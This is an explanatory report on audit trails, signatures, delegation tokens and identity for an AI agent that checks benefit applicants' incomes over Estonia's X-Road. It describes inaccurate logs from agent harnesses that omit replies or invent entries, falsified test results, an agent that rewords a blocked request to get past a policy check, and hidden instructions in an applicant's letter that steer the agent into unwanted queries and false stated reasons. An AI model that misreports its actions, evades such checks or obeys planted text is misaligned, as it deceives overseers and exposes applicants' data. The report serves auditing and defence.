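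| Message content in the log | logged in full | operator sets a national default, administrator can override it |

The organisation can download a record until the server deletes it from its database. The download is a signed container, a single file with the message, the signature, the certificate status response and the timestamp. NIIS's *Signed Document Download and Verification Manual* (2015) describes a program that checks the container and shows who signed the message and when. The check does not require the other party's cooperation. In the manual's example, the certification authority produced the status response at 08:47 and the timestamp followed at 09:31.

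The program needs a list of trusted certificates, which the user can download from the same security server. An auditor investigating the benefits office should get this list from a server that the office does not control. Otherwise, the office could add its own certificate authority to it and present forged messages as genuine.

The legal weight of the signatures also depends on local choices. EU law calls an organisation's signature a seal and distinguishes between advanced and qualified seals. According to NIIS, X-Road produces qualified seals only if the organisation keeps its key in a hardware security module, a device built to protect keys, and its certification authority is on the EU's list of trusted providers. Otherwise, the seals are advanced. NIIS's *Making of X-Road 8* (2024) adds that batch signatures do not fully conform to the technical specifications of eIDAS, the EU regulation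 on electronic signatures. A lawyer could use this to challenge a signature, and standard software may not be able to verify it, although the mathematics is no weaker.

### Logging without the content

A full log of the agent's work would contain the addresses, incomes and property of 1,000 applicants, and by default the security server stores it unencrypted. Some organisations prefer to keep less. NIIS's *Message Logging in X-Road 7* sets out three modes:

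- Full logging stores the headers and the body of each message.
- Metadata logging stores only the X-Road headers, such as the sender, service and identifier.
- With logging disabled, the server stores nothing and needs no timestamps.

An administrator can choose between full and metadata logging for each of an organisation's systems, but can disable logging only for the entire server. The servers sign and encrypt messages in transit in all three modes.

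With metadata logging, the signature can no longer serve as proof. The tax authority's server signs a digest of the complete response, including the 1,400 euros, but the office's log keeps the headers, an empty body and the signature. Without the amount, a reader cannot reproduce the digest, so the verification program always reports that the signature is not valid. It would report the same thing if someone had altered the headers, so the reader cannot tell an unaltered entry from an altered one. NIIS's *X-Road Logs Explained* (2018) concludes that such a log is useful only for reports and statistics.

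The privacy argument for this mode depends partly on how an organisation classifies its security server. If the server is part of the benefits office's case system, the log stays within a system that already holds the same personal data. If the server is a separate system, a full log may create another database of personal data with its own legal obligations. NIIS finds the first view more logical because modern information systems usually have many connected parts, but national rules may differ.

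One full log is enough to preserve a verifiable copy of both messages. If the office stores only metadata but the tax authority logs in full, the tax authority's copies will still pass the check. The two organisations should agree on who keeps what, because if each assumes that the other has the full version, neither may have a verifiable copy.

### If one side deletes its archive, or both do

The office's archive is more useful than the tax authority's. If the tax authority deletes its records, the office still has a response signed by the tax authority. That response contains the hash of the office's request, so it proves both what the office asked and what the tax authority answered.

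If the office deletes its records, the tax authority can use the office's signature to prove that the office asked. Its proof of the answer is weaker, because the response carries only its own signature and the office signs nothing to confirm which figure it received. The timestamp prevents the tax authority from inventing a different answer months later and backdating it to that night. But a manipulated security server could sign two answers within the same minute, then send one and log the other, and only the office's copy would expose this.

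Deleting some of the messages in a batch can leave a trace. The agent makes about six queries a minute, so the office's server timestamps about 12 messages as a batch. If someone deletes one of them, the proofs for some of the remaining messages still contain hashes that depend on it. An auditor who rebuilds the tree from the archive will find a hash that matches no archived message. Deleting the whole batch removes this trace, after which only the tax authority's records can reveal the gap.

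Evidence may go missing more often through neglect than through fraud. X-Road moves old records into archive files, but each organisation has to transfer these to long-term storage itself. An appeal against a benefits decision may take years, so an office that leaves the files on its security server's disk could lose the evidence before anyone asks for it.

X-Road's protection also depends on different people controlling the two archives. Estonia had 725 member organisations and 164 security servers in December 2020, so many members must have shared a server. NIIS (2025) mentions connections in which both parties use the same server. When they do, one administrator could delete both records and may also have access to both organisations' signing keys.

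Only the office and the tax authority have copies of the messages. The timestamping authority receives just a digest of each batch, which does not reveal how many messages the batch held or what they contained. If the office and the tax authority collude, they can delete a real exchange or agree to disable logging before it happens, but they cannot create a convincing exchange for a past date, because they cannot obtain an old timestamp.

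If a data protection authority held a digest of each night's archive, it could detect later deletions even if both parties to a query cooperated to hide them. It would still miss queries that neither server had logged. X-Road also has no record of queries that bypass it, such as when a database administrator opens the tax register directly.

### What Estonia's auditors found

The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Administration and reliability of X-Road* examined whether the Estonian Information System Authority, which manages the country's X-Road, had dealt with the main risks. By then the system offered 2,741 services and carried nearly 133 million queries in one month, more than half the total for all of 2011. Auditors found that the authority and the members they examined generally had the necessary measures in place. The central components had caused one significant interruption in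 three years.

The weaknesses the auditors found were in the organisations around the software. Some register holders had no agreements with the organisations that used their data, and few checked whether users complied with existing agreements. None of the audited national authorities checked a private company's security before signing an agreement. Companies only promised that they had the required measures.

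These gaps weaken the evidence, and cryptography cannot fix that. A signature from a company's security server proves that someone used the company's key. If intruders control that server, they can send queries with valid signatures and timestamps, which will be recorded in the register's log as the company's. Where an agreement is missing, an auditor can prove that an organisation asked for someone's income but has no document stating which purposes the register holder had accepted.

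The audit office recommended that the Information System Authority initiate an amendment to make the X-Road regulation more precise, and that it develop a system for inspecting private members. The authority preferred to put detailed requirements into members' contracts. It agreed that both public and private members needed checking, but said effective control of private companies would first require a review of its legal powers. It also promised to test recovery of the central components regularly and to document the tests, which it had run only irregularly.

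### X-Road 8

X-Road 8, the next major version, is due in the week of 14 December 2026 (Kivimäki, 2026, *X-Road 8 “Spaceship” is cleared for launch!*). It renames the security server the "connector" and the central server the "registry". The message protocols between information systems and security servers, and between security servers, stay the same. Organisations can therefore upgrade at different times, once the operator has upgraded the central server.

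X-Road 8 also issues each member a digital credential that proves its membership. The credential takes the member's identifier from the existing signing certificate, so the certification authority remains the basis of trust. The credential will not identify a particular AI agent, although Kivimäki notes that X-Road could introduce other kinds of credential later.

Automated agreements on data use are a more substantial addition. Existing access rights determine which organisation may use a service. The new agreements can also set conditions for access and rules for what the recipient may do with the data afterwards. They could fill the gap that the Estonian auditors found, since a register holder could require an agreement before releasing any data. But X-Road's record of the exchange ends when the answer reaches the office. The office's own logs would have to record whether the agent then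 copied an income figure into another case.

NIIS announced in 2024 that X-Road 8 would support individual signatures as well as batch signatures, and containers that fully meet the EU specifications. An organisation that chooses individual signatures gains compatibility but needs hardware fast enough to sign every message. Versions of X-Road 7 from 7.6.0 can verify such signatures. NIIS stopped adding features to X-Road 7 after version 7.8.0 in February 2026, but intends to maintain it beyond this year.

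### When an algorithm weakens

Archives may have to outlast the cryptography that protects them. X-Road's developers have already replaced its hash functions once, moving from MD5 and SHA-1 to SHA-512 around 2010, according to Cybernetica, the Estonian technology company where Ansper is chief technology officer.

Replacing the signatures will be harder. X-Road uses RSA keys and, since version 7.6.0, optionally elliptic-curve keys. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate either kind of secret key from its public key and forge an organisation's signature. It would weaken hash functions much less, and Cybernetica (2025) advises doubling the length of their output to compensate.

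The University of Tartu studied the problem for NIIS from June to December 2025, and NIIS published the result in January 2026. NIIS's *Migration of X-Road to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025) argues that migration is urgent because of the risk to confidentiality. An attacker can record encrypted register data today and decrypt it once a suitable quantum computer exists, which matters for data that must stay secret for decades. Kivimäki lists gradual support for quantum-resistant cryptography among the plans for later versions of X-Road 8.

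Signatures have a lower priority in European planning. Da Pieve (2026), in a presentation for the European Commission, calls their migration "less urgent but more complex" and considers none of the current quantum-resistant signature methods ideal. The lower urgency makes sense for live traffic, because an attacker who learns to forge signatures in 2035 cannot send a message in 2026. EU countries are due to have national transition plans by the end of 2026. According to Cybernetica, they should complete the transition by 2030 for high-risk uses and by 2035 for medium-risk ones.

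Archives need a separate timetable. Suppose the tax authority signed the answer of 1,400 euros in March 2026 and someone finds a way to forge such signatures in 2032. A forger could then produce an answer of 14,000 euros with an equally valid signature. A timestamp from March 2026 distinguishes the real answer from the forgery only if the forger cannot fake the timestamp too. A timestamp is also a signature, so the forger can fake it if it uses the same algorithm.

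The usual solution is to add a new timestamp with a stronger algorithm before the old one fails. Suppose the office does this in 2030, and the new timestamp covers the message, its signature, the certificate status response and the first timestamp. A court in 2040 could then use the new timestamp to prove that all four existed in 2030, when nobody could forge the old signatures. The first timestamp is therefore genuine, and it proves that the tax authority's signature existed in March 2026.

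If the hash function is weakening, the office must compute new digests from the original messages. A new timestamp on the old digests would not be enough, because someone might find a different message with the same old digest. In either case, a single new timestamp on the root of a Merkle tree can cover all 2.2 million messages that the agent's 1.1 million queries leave in the office's archive each year.

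It is harder to know when to renew the timestamps. Progress towards a quantum computer might give several years' warning, but a new mathematical attack might give none, and a timestamp added after an algorithm is broken can't prove what existed before then. A digest of the archive held by an audit office since 2026 gives some protection, because it relies on the hash function and the audit office's own records, not on any signature. Each organisation also has to renew the timestamps on its own archive, since X-Road leaves long-term storage to its members. Renewal is pointless for records logged as metadata only, because nobody could verify the original signatures even on the day the server stored them.

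## Recording which agent asked, for whom and with what authority

X-Road messages can record which agent made a query and what the benefits office has allowed it to do. But the office fills in most of these details itself, and the register holder accepts them without checking.

### What X-Road identifies

X-Road's *Message Protocol for REST* has one mandatory identity header, "X-Road-Client". It contains the code of the member organisation and, optionally, of one of its information systems, called a subsystem. For example, the benefits office might send EE/GOV/70001234/housing. The signing certificate confirms the organisation's identity.

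The optional "X-Road-UserId" header names the user whose action started the request, and "X-Road-Issue", also optional, refers to the application or document that made it necessary. The office could enter a caseworker who is on holiday and a case that closed last year, and X-Road would still sign and deliver the query. The signature covers the headers, so the office can't later deny having named that caseworker, but it doesn't prove that the name is correct.

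For example, the documentation for Pääsuke, the Estonian service that stores who may represent whom, requires the user header whenever a real person makes a request but lets a background process omit it. Pääsuke uses the value for logging, not to check access. The benefits agent's nightly run is arguably a background process, so the agent could leave the field empty and still follow these rules.

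With existing technology, the office can register the agent as a separate subsystem, such as EE/GOV/70001234/benefits-agent. The tax authority could then allow the agent fewer services than the caseworkers' system, block it separately and count its queries. The tax authority would still depend on the office to keep other software from using that subsystem, because the certificate identifies only the organisation.

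### Headers for third parties and tokens

X-Road's *Third Party Representation Extension* is meant for portals that query registers for other institutions, some of which cannot join X-Road. The portal signs the request, and a "represented party" header names the institution that started the query and will receive the answer. The header has two text fields, a mandatory code and an optional class.

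The represented-party header would suit a contractor that is an X-Road member and sends queries for the benefits office. The contractor would sign the query, and the header would name the office. The header would not suit identifying the agent, because the agent acts for the office and naming it as the represented party would reverse the relationship. The header's two text fields also leave no room for an expiry time, a list of permitted data or the office's signature confirming that it appointed the contractor.

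X-Road's *Security Token Extension* (2017) is more flexible. It defines an optional header for security tokens, mainly JSON Web Tokens (JWTs). A JWT is a short text with named fields, called claims, and normally a signature. It can name the agent and the principal, list the agent's rights and set an expiry time. The extension applies to SOAP, the older of X-Road's two message formats. In the newer REST format, organisations can define their own headers, which the security server must pass on unmodified, so REST messages can also carry a token.

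X-Road's security server transports the token, a JWT, without checking it, so an expired or forged token would arrive inside a message with a valid X-Road signature. The tax register's own software has to check it. By default, the security server logs the token with the rest of the SOAP message. An office that turns off logging of message bodies to protect its applicants' privacy also removes the token from the log, and so loses its evidence of the agent's authority.

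### Agents that use someone else's account

Many agents have no identity of their own and log in as the person they work for. Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, compares such an agent with an accountant who files a company's taxes in Estonia. The accountant logs in under her own name, and the tax system can distinguish her from the owner and check what the owner has allowed her to do and when her authority ends. When an agent does the same work through the owner's login, the system can identify only the owner. The tax and customs portal offers at least 191 separate permissions for reporting, but they don't restrict an agent that has the owner's full access.

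Suppose the benefits agent runs under the account of a caseworker named Mari. The tax register's log will show that Mari looked up 1,000 people's incomes overnight. If Mari also looks up her neighbour, that query will be one of 1,001 under her name, and she can plausibly blame the agent. If the agent looks up someone it shouldn't, Mari may have to explain a query she knew nothing about. When she leaves her job and an administrator closes her account, the agent will stop working, which gives the office a reason to keep the account open.

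A shared service account keeps Mari from being blamed but doesn't show who used it. Several agents, a batch program and the contractor's technicians may all use it, and the office cannot block one without blocking the others. Such accounts often rely on a fixed API key, a secret string that gives access to anyone who has it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) advises against using these keys for agents because they are usually long-lived, hard to replace and not tied to any identity.

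An account with broad rights can also make an agent what security researchers call a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own authority to do something the person asking had no right to do. A trainee allowed to see only open housing cases could ask the agent about a closed one, and the agent would fetch the data because its account has access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, concludes that a valid credential is not enough and that a system should check at each action whose authority the agent is using and for what task.

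### How an agent obtains a delegation token

A delegation token is a signed statement of what a specific agent may do for a specific principal. Kasselman and colleagues propose using OAuth 2.0 for these tokens, the standard behind the screens that ask users whether an app may see their calendar. They work for companies including Amazon Web Services, Okta and OpenAI, and wrote their proposal for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. An IETF working group has since adopted their July 2026 text as the basis of its own draft, *draft-ietf-wimse-aims*.

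In OAuth, an authorisation server issues the tokens. If a citizen wants a personal agent to read her tax record, the process has five steps:

1. The agent sends the citizen to the authorisation server in her browser.
2. She logs in there and approves the access that the agent has requested.
3. The server sends the agent a code.
4. The agent proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token.
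5. The agent presents the token to the tax register, which checks it and answers.

The agent never receives the citizen's login details, and the server can identify both the agent and the citizen. Tools that log in with the citizen's own Smart-ID do not keep the two separate in this way.

The benefits agent works at night, when nobody is there to approve anything, so the office has to authorise it in advance. If the office and the tax authority have separate authorisation servers, the agent exchanges the office's token for a signed grant addressed to the tax authority's server. It presents the grant there and receives a token for the income service. This lets the tax authority apply its own rules before the agent sends any queries.

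The finished token identifies the agent in a claim called "client_id" and the principal in one called "sub", short for subject. Another IETF draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), says that "sub" should identify the user, but its sample token has the agent there. The draft describes the field names as placeholders. If two agencies made opposite choices in production, an auditor combining their logs would mistake agents for principals.

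A token can limit the agent in several ways:

- **Data:** the agent may read an applicant's total income but not the full tax return.
- **Purpose:** the agent may use the income service only for housing support.
- **Time:** the token expires after five minutes, or at the end of the night.
- **Amount:** the agent may send at most 1,000 queries.

The register can check the data and time limits from the token and the query alone. The limit on amount is harder to check because an agent can present the same token repeatedly, so the register has to keep a count. Purpose is the hardest to check, since the same income query could come from an agent working on a housing decision or acting for someone who is merely curious.

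Anyone who steals an ordinary access token can use it until it expires. Kasselman and colleagues therefore describe methods in which the agent also signs each request with a secret key that never leaves its system. They forbid giving the language model access to the credentials, because hidden instructions in a document could cause the model to reveal them. Under this rule, the white text in an applicant's letter could not make the model print the token, but it could still lead the agent to send an unwanted query within its limits.

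They also recommend that registers log a token's identifier or hash instead of the token itself, in case a thief reads the log. A hash is safer, but a later reader can verify the delegation only if someone kept the original token. Tokens that expire quickly and require the agent's key reduce this conflict between security and verification, because an archived copy still serves as evidence but no longer gives access.

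### Passing a narrower grant to a sub-agent

If the benefits agent delegates the income check to another company's sub-agent, it should not pass on its own token, which may allow more access than the check needs. It can instead use OAuth Token Exchange, an IETF standard, to request a new token for the sub-agent from the authorisation server. The new token could allow access only to the income service and expire after ten minutes.

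Under the standard, a claim called "act", short for actor, records the hand-over. In the sub-agent's token, "sub" still names the office and "act" names the sub-agent. A second "act" claim inside the first names the benefits agent. The server adds another layer with each further hand-over, so a reader can follow the chain from the agent that sent the query back to the principal. The inner layers are for information only, so a register bases its decision on the principal and the current agent, and the rest of the chain is mainly for the audit.

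Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each hand-over also produce a delegation record, which names the agent that passed on authority, the agent that received it, the scope and the expiry time. No agent in the chain may remove or reorder earlier records. In their example, a traveller asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. The traveller, a booking agency and an airline each ran one of the three agents involved, and without linked records the traveller cannot tell whose agent made the mistake.

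An auditor has to check that no grant exceeds the one above it. The sample records in the draft, which are only illustrations, would fail this check. In them, an agent with permission to read and change a calendar gives a sub-agent permission to send email, and no record shows where the first agent got the email permission. An auditor who looked only at the sub-agent's grant would find nothing wrong.

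Limits on amounts need a further check. If the benefits agent may send 1,000 queries and gives two sub-agents a limit of 1,000 each, neither exceeds its parent's limit, but together they could send 2,000. To prevent this, the tax register would have to count all queries made under the office's original grant, whichever agent sent them.

An agent can also act for several principals. One company's income checker might work for 30 municipalities and hold a token from each. If it uses one municipality's token to answer another's question, the register's log will name the wrong principal, even though every signature is valid. Surapani and colleagues note that chains of authority can branch and merge, so a log designed to record a single line from principal to agent will sometimes be misleading.

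A full chain also reveals how the organisations in it work. The tax authority would learn which subcontractors the office's contractor uses and roughly how it divides up the work. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain with an opaque identifier when a query leaves an organisation. The office would then have to keep the key to these identifiers for as long as the register keeps its log, or no one could recover the chains behind the entries.

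### Withdrawing a grant

Suppose the contractor discovers at 01:00 that the agent has been following hidden instructions, and the office immediately withdraws its authority. If the registers are not notified, a token that lasts until 06:00 would allow almost 1,900 more queries at the agent's usual speed. A five-minute token would allow about 30. Kasselman and colleagues therefore treat short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. The drawback is that the agent needs a new token every few minutes, so it stops working if the authorisation server fails.

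They also describe how the authorisation server could use a notification system, the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, to tell each register that a grant has ended or that an agent seems to be compromised. A register that receives such a message must stop accepting the affected tokens without undue delay, even if it recently checked them and stored the result.

Anyone reading the log later needs to know when the withdrawal took effect. If the tax register answered a query at 01:02 and received the withdrawal message at 01:03, the office would consider the query unauthorised, but the register may have acted correctly. The log should therefore record both when the office withdrew the authority and when the register received the message. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a record for every change of authority, with the old rights, the new rights, the cause and the person or system responsible. By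 reading these records in order, an auditor can work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment.

Existing delegation services may not offer this. Pääsuke returns only the authorisations valid at the time of the request, so a query in May will not show whom an agent could represent in March. It stores the name of each role but not the role's individual rights, which the e-service concerned keeps. A tax authority that relied on Pääsuke would have to log each reply and keep old versions of its own role definitions.

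### What the draft standards require in a log

Kasselman and colleagues list what every audit log must record at a minimum:

- the agent's verified identifier
- the user or system that delegated authority, if any
- the service that the agent used
- the action that it requested and whether the service allowed it
- the time and an identifier that links related events
- any security assessment that influenced the decision
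- any withdrawal of rights and its cause

The draft requires the log to be tamper-evident, but its list of what to log is too short for a government register because it omits the purpose of the query and the answer. The draft also doesn't specify how to translate a task written in ordinary language into specific access rights. Someone at the office would have to decide that "check tonight's housing applications" means access to one income figure per applicant.

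*Workload Authorization Grant*, by Carleton (2026) of Anthropic, adapts the working group's approach to platforms that host many agents for each customer. It requires that the platform never reassign one agent's identifier to another. Otherwise, a log entry from March could seem to refer to an agent that the contractor did not start until June.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper addresses how organisations should identify and control agents that work with limited supervision, and outlines a project to adapt existing identity systems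 to such agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses.

The centre has released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In a post based on the responses, NIST warns against returning to outdated security practices and describes many of the problems with agents as decades old. A register holder that wants to identify agents today can therefore use mature components, such as OAuth, but has no finished standard for combining them.

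### Estonia's identity codes for agents

On 17 June 2026, an advisory board to Estonia's prime minister agreed that the country would create digital identities for AI agents, or "AI ID codes". Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed the board's proposal to develop a system that lets agents act for people, companies or organisations within limits that others can verify and audit. According to the Estonian Government, an owner might allow an agent only to view data, prepare a document or spend up to a certain amount. Stan (2026), in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*, writes that the aim is to spare people from handing a bot their entire digital identity.

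The decision sets the goal but leaves most of the design open. Ilves describes one version under discussion, in a personal account that does not represent government policy. A person would request a machine identity in the same format as an Estonian personal code, but from a separate series that might begin with 9. A separate register would link the identity to its owner, who could then give it limited rights, as a company does with its accountant. Contrary to some headlines, the agents would gain neither legal personhood nor new rights.

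In the Estonian design, a code beginning with 9 in an access log would show that software had acted and would lead to its owner, but would not show which software it was. One code serves all of a person's agents, because someone might run dozens of them in many versions on a single day. The IETF approach, from Kasselman and colleagues, requires a unique identifier for each agent. The Estonian approach is more convenient for owners, who can change their software without renewing every permission, while the IETF approach would better suit an investigator who needs to find the one faulty agent among twelve. A log could record both the owner's code and the agent's identifier.

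The new codes might fit into existing systems quite easily. Pääsuke accepts any identifier that consists of a country prefix and up to 256 further characters, so a code such as EE9 followed by ten digits would pass its format check. But Pääsuke currently defines a delegate as a natural or legal person, so Estonia would have to decide how an agent fits that definition.

The identity codes concern how a person or company gives authority to an agent. The Estonian Information System Authority's Reason Reserve project, which began in May 2026, mainly covers the public body's side. It will define how a service can establish whom an agent represents, what the service needs to know about the people responsible, and which existing standards are sufficient. It will also test one complete service with agents.

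The authority has already set some principles. Agents should receive only the rights they need for a task, owners must be able to withdraw those rights, and it must be possible to find out what an agent did and under what authority. The technical architecture will depend on further analysis and tests. As of late October 2026, the authority had not announced a date for consulting potential suppliers. The project concentrates on agents that act for people and businesses, although a tax register could use similar checks on a benefits office's agent.

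### A sample record for one query

The following record shows what the tax authority could log when the income-checking sub-agent asks about one applicant. It combines X-Road's headers with fields from the IETF drafts, and adds the purpose, the answer and the software versions. "Verified" means the tax authority can check the value without relying on the office or its contractors. The tax authority still has to trust the authorisation server that signed the token, so the contractor whose agents the token describes should not operate that server.

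| Field | Value | Verified or asserted |
|---|---|---|
| Query identifier | 7c41-0412 | asserted by the office |
| Time received | 12 March 2026, 01:14:09 | asserted by the tax authority; a timestamp proves the query existed by 01:15 |
| Requesting organisation | municipal benefits office | verified by certificate |
| Subsystem | benefits-agent | asserted by the office |
| User | none, scheduled run | asserted by the office |
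| Case | HS-2026-0412 | asserted by the agent |
| Principal | municipal benefits office | verified by the token's signature |
| Agent | income-checker-3 | verified by the agent's key |
| Agent operator | the contractor's subcontractor | verified only if the token's issuer has checked it |
| Delegation chain | office, benefits agent, income checker | verified by the token's signature |
| Grant | total income, for housing support, up to 1,000 queries, until 06:00 | verified by the token's signature |
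| Status of the grant | active at 01:12 | verified with the authorisation server |
| Stated reason | "Income of applicant's partner needed" | asserted by the agent |
| Model | name and release number | asserted by the agent operator |
| Tool | income-lookup 2.3.1 | asserted by the agent operator |
| Instructions to the agent | digest of the text | asserted by the agent operator |
| Data requested | one named person's total income | verified, since the register received the request |
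| Decision | allowed | the tax authority's own record |
| Answer | digest of the response | verified by the tax authority's signature |

The model and tool versions matter because an agent's behaviour can change without any change to its name or rights. If the operator installs a new model on 12 March and the agent starts looking up applicants' relatives, the version field lets an investigator connect the two. The digest of the instructions serves the same purpose, provided the operator keeps the original text. Most of these values stay the same all night, so the register can store them once and refer to them in each entry.

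Some asserted fields could be verified. Kasselman and colleagues describe checking an agent's software and environment before it receives credentials, sometimes using evidence from the computer's hardware. Such a check could confirm that the operator runs version 2.3.1 of the lookup tool. The check is less helpful if the language model runs on another company's servers, because the operator can then prove only which model it requested.

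The tax authority can also check that the principal in the token matches the organisation in the certificate and that the query doesn't exceed the grant. It can't verify the case number by itself, because the benefits office holds the case file. An auditor with access to both organisations' records could check whether case 0412 exists and whether the applicant has a partner.

### When the agent states its own purpose

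The stated reason is the least reliable field in the record. An official's reason is also only an assertion, but officials take a risk if they invent one. A language model can easily produce a plausible reason for any query. If hidden text in a letter misleads an agent into looking up a woman's address, the same text may also mislead it into recording the reason as "address needed for housing application".

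The reason is still somewhat useful as a claim to check against other records. "Income of applicant's partner needed" is suspicious if the application lists no partner. A general phrase such as "eligibility check" would fit every query, so the office should require the agent to name the person's role in the case and the rule that requires the information.

A recorded purpose is more useful if the office sets it before the agent starts. The grant in the sample record permits income queries for housing support, and the agent can't change it. A reader then knows what the office approved, though not whether a particular query served that purpose. Kasselman and colleagues similarly require any approval that a person gives during a task to be backed by a verifiable grant from the authorisation server, not just a click in the agent's own interface.

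Before the night begins, the office could also fix whose data the agent may request by building a Merkle tree from the personal codes of its 1,000 applicants and putting the root in the grant. The agent would send an inclusion proof with each income query, and the tax register would reject queries about anyone not on the list. The office would have to add a random value to each code before hashing it. Otherwise, the register's operator could try every possible personal code and find out who else had applied for support.

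This would stop the agent from looking up an unrelated person's income, whatever reason it gave. It would also stop some legitimate queries, such as one about an adult who lives at the address but is not listed on the application. The agent would have to leave that case for the morning, when a caseworker could decide whether to add the person. An office that uses agents because they can follow unexpected leads may find this too restrictive, but the log would contain a human decision for each exception.

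For queries within the list, an investigator needs to know what the agent had read before it asked. Surapani and colleagues distinguish between the chain of authority, which shows who allowed an action, and the origin of the information that prompted it. A properly authorized query can still result from a stranger's instructions. The office could log the digest of every document in the agent's working text at the time of each query. The applicant's letter with the white text would then be on a short list of files to examine, whatever purpose the agent had stated.

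## Who should write the record: the agent, a gateway or the register

The agent's side supplies most of the information that explains a query, such as the case number and the stated reason. The register has first-hand knowledge only of what it received and what it returned. Between the two, the agent's operator can place a gateway, a separate program through which the agent's queries pass on their way to the register. All three can keep a log, and each log has different gaps:

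| Writer | What it can see | What it could falsify | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | instructions, documents, stated reasons, queries, answers and what the agent did with them | any entry | anything its programmers did not make it log |
| A gateway run by the agent operator | every query and answer that passes through it, including queries it blocks | any entry, if the operator wants it to | queries that take another route, and why the agent asked |
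| The register | every query that reaches it, the token and its own answer | its own entries and answers | blocked queries, the agent's reasons and later uses of the answer |

### Logs kept by the agent's own software

A language model only produces text. A program around it, called a harness, carries out the tool calls that the model requests, returns the results and usually writes the log as well. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it. The verdicts came from a language model that read the code. A model from another company gave the same verdict on 15 of the 16 frameworks and also found none that passed.

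They then tested whether a hash chain would help by adding one to the log of aider, a harness for programming agents, and making aider write false entries as it worked. In 14 runs, aider left the model's reply out of the log. In another 14, it added a sentence the model had never written, which reported a test run. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

These logs were already false when aider wrote them, so the result was predictable. It still matters because vendors often offer a signed or chained log as an audit trail, as Zhao (2026) points out when citing the experiment in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*.

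Logs can also lose information without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the researchers ran as released, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent refused the reply, asked for a single call and logged neither the reply nor the refusal. Refusals like this, and refusals of calls with invalid arguments, left gaps in the logs of 19 of 28 runs with one model. The refused calls never ran, so a register would have no trace of them either, and an investigator would never find out if the benefits agent had tried to look up a neighbour in one of them.

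Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 logs and asked language models and people whether anyone had altered them. One model recognised 49% of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Another recognised 85% but suspected 42% of the originals. The human panel, voting by majority, recognised 37%. When a whole reply was missing, the two models tested on this could not distinguish the log from an unaltered one.

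### A second log outside the harness

The same experiment included a second, outside log that the harness could not write to. A proxy between the harness and the model recorded all traffic between them, and the test environment recorded every program start and file change. The researchers counted anything that appeared only in the outside log as an omission, and anything that appeared only in the harness's log as an invention or a change. This comparison found all 14 omissions and all 14 inventions.

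Because the researchers knew in advance what they had falsified, they also ran a harder test, fixing the comparison rules before producing 84 new runs with another company's model. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 original logs. In an earlier set of 115 honest logs, it had wrongly flagged 37 under the exceptions they had named beforehand, mostly because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model. After they added more exceptions, it flagged only one. Anyone who compares two logs of register queries will need a similar list of harmless differences, and should write it before seeing the results.

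The position of the second log also matters. In a further 14 runs, the researchers changed failing test results to passing ones before either the model or the harness's log received them, so the record of model traffic contained the same false results. The test environment's separate record of whether each test program ended in failure exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

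Suppose the contractor's software changed an income of 1,400 euros to 14,000 while passing it from the tax register to the benefits agent. A log of the agent's conversation with the model would correctly show that the agent read 14,000. To find the true figure, an investigator would need the tax register's copy or a log entry made before the change.

The company that provides the model may hold another useful copy of the record. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's records of 708 model calls, and every one matched their own log exactly. A contractor that rewrote its own logs could not change the provider's copy. Keeping that copy reduces applicants' privacy, because a provider that stores the benefits agent's calls also holds the incomes and addresses of 1,000 applicants.

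These experiments used programming tasks of at most seven minutes and assumed that whoever ran the test environment was honest. A night of register queries is longer but more regular, which should make the comparison easier.

### A gateway between the agent and the registers

A gateway can block a query as well as record it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. Aegis allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. It then records the tool, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision in a signed hash chain.

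Across 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took at most 23.1 milliseconds longer. For the benefits agent's 3,000 queries, that would add about 25 seconds over eight hours. False alarms would cause more trouble than the delay. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set, but also flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate it would hold up about 36 legitimate queries a night, which caseworkers would have to sort out in the morning.

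A gateway is the natural place to record failed attempts, because if it blocks a query for a woman's address, the population register never receives the query. The agent might then reword its request and succeed. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that fails a policy check on an email, changes the text and gets approval on the second attempt. Without the first attempt in the log, a reader cannot tell whether the agent was doing routine work or getting round a rule.

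Agent Flight Recorder, the logging system that publishes digests on a blockchain, also runs on the operator's side. Each entry has separate fields for the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the documents involved, the software versions and the agent that delegated the task. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning because its form varies between providers and their contracts may forbid logging it.

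Separate fields make a long log much easier to search. In a simulated incident, a text search for policy checks returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant. A search of the policy field returned just that one. The designers wrote both the incident and the searches, so real investigations may show a smaller difference.

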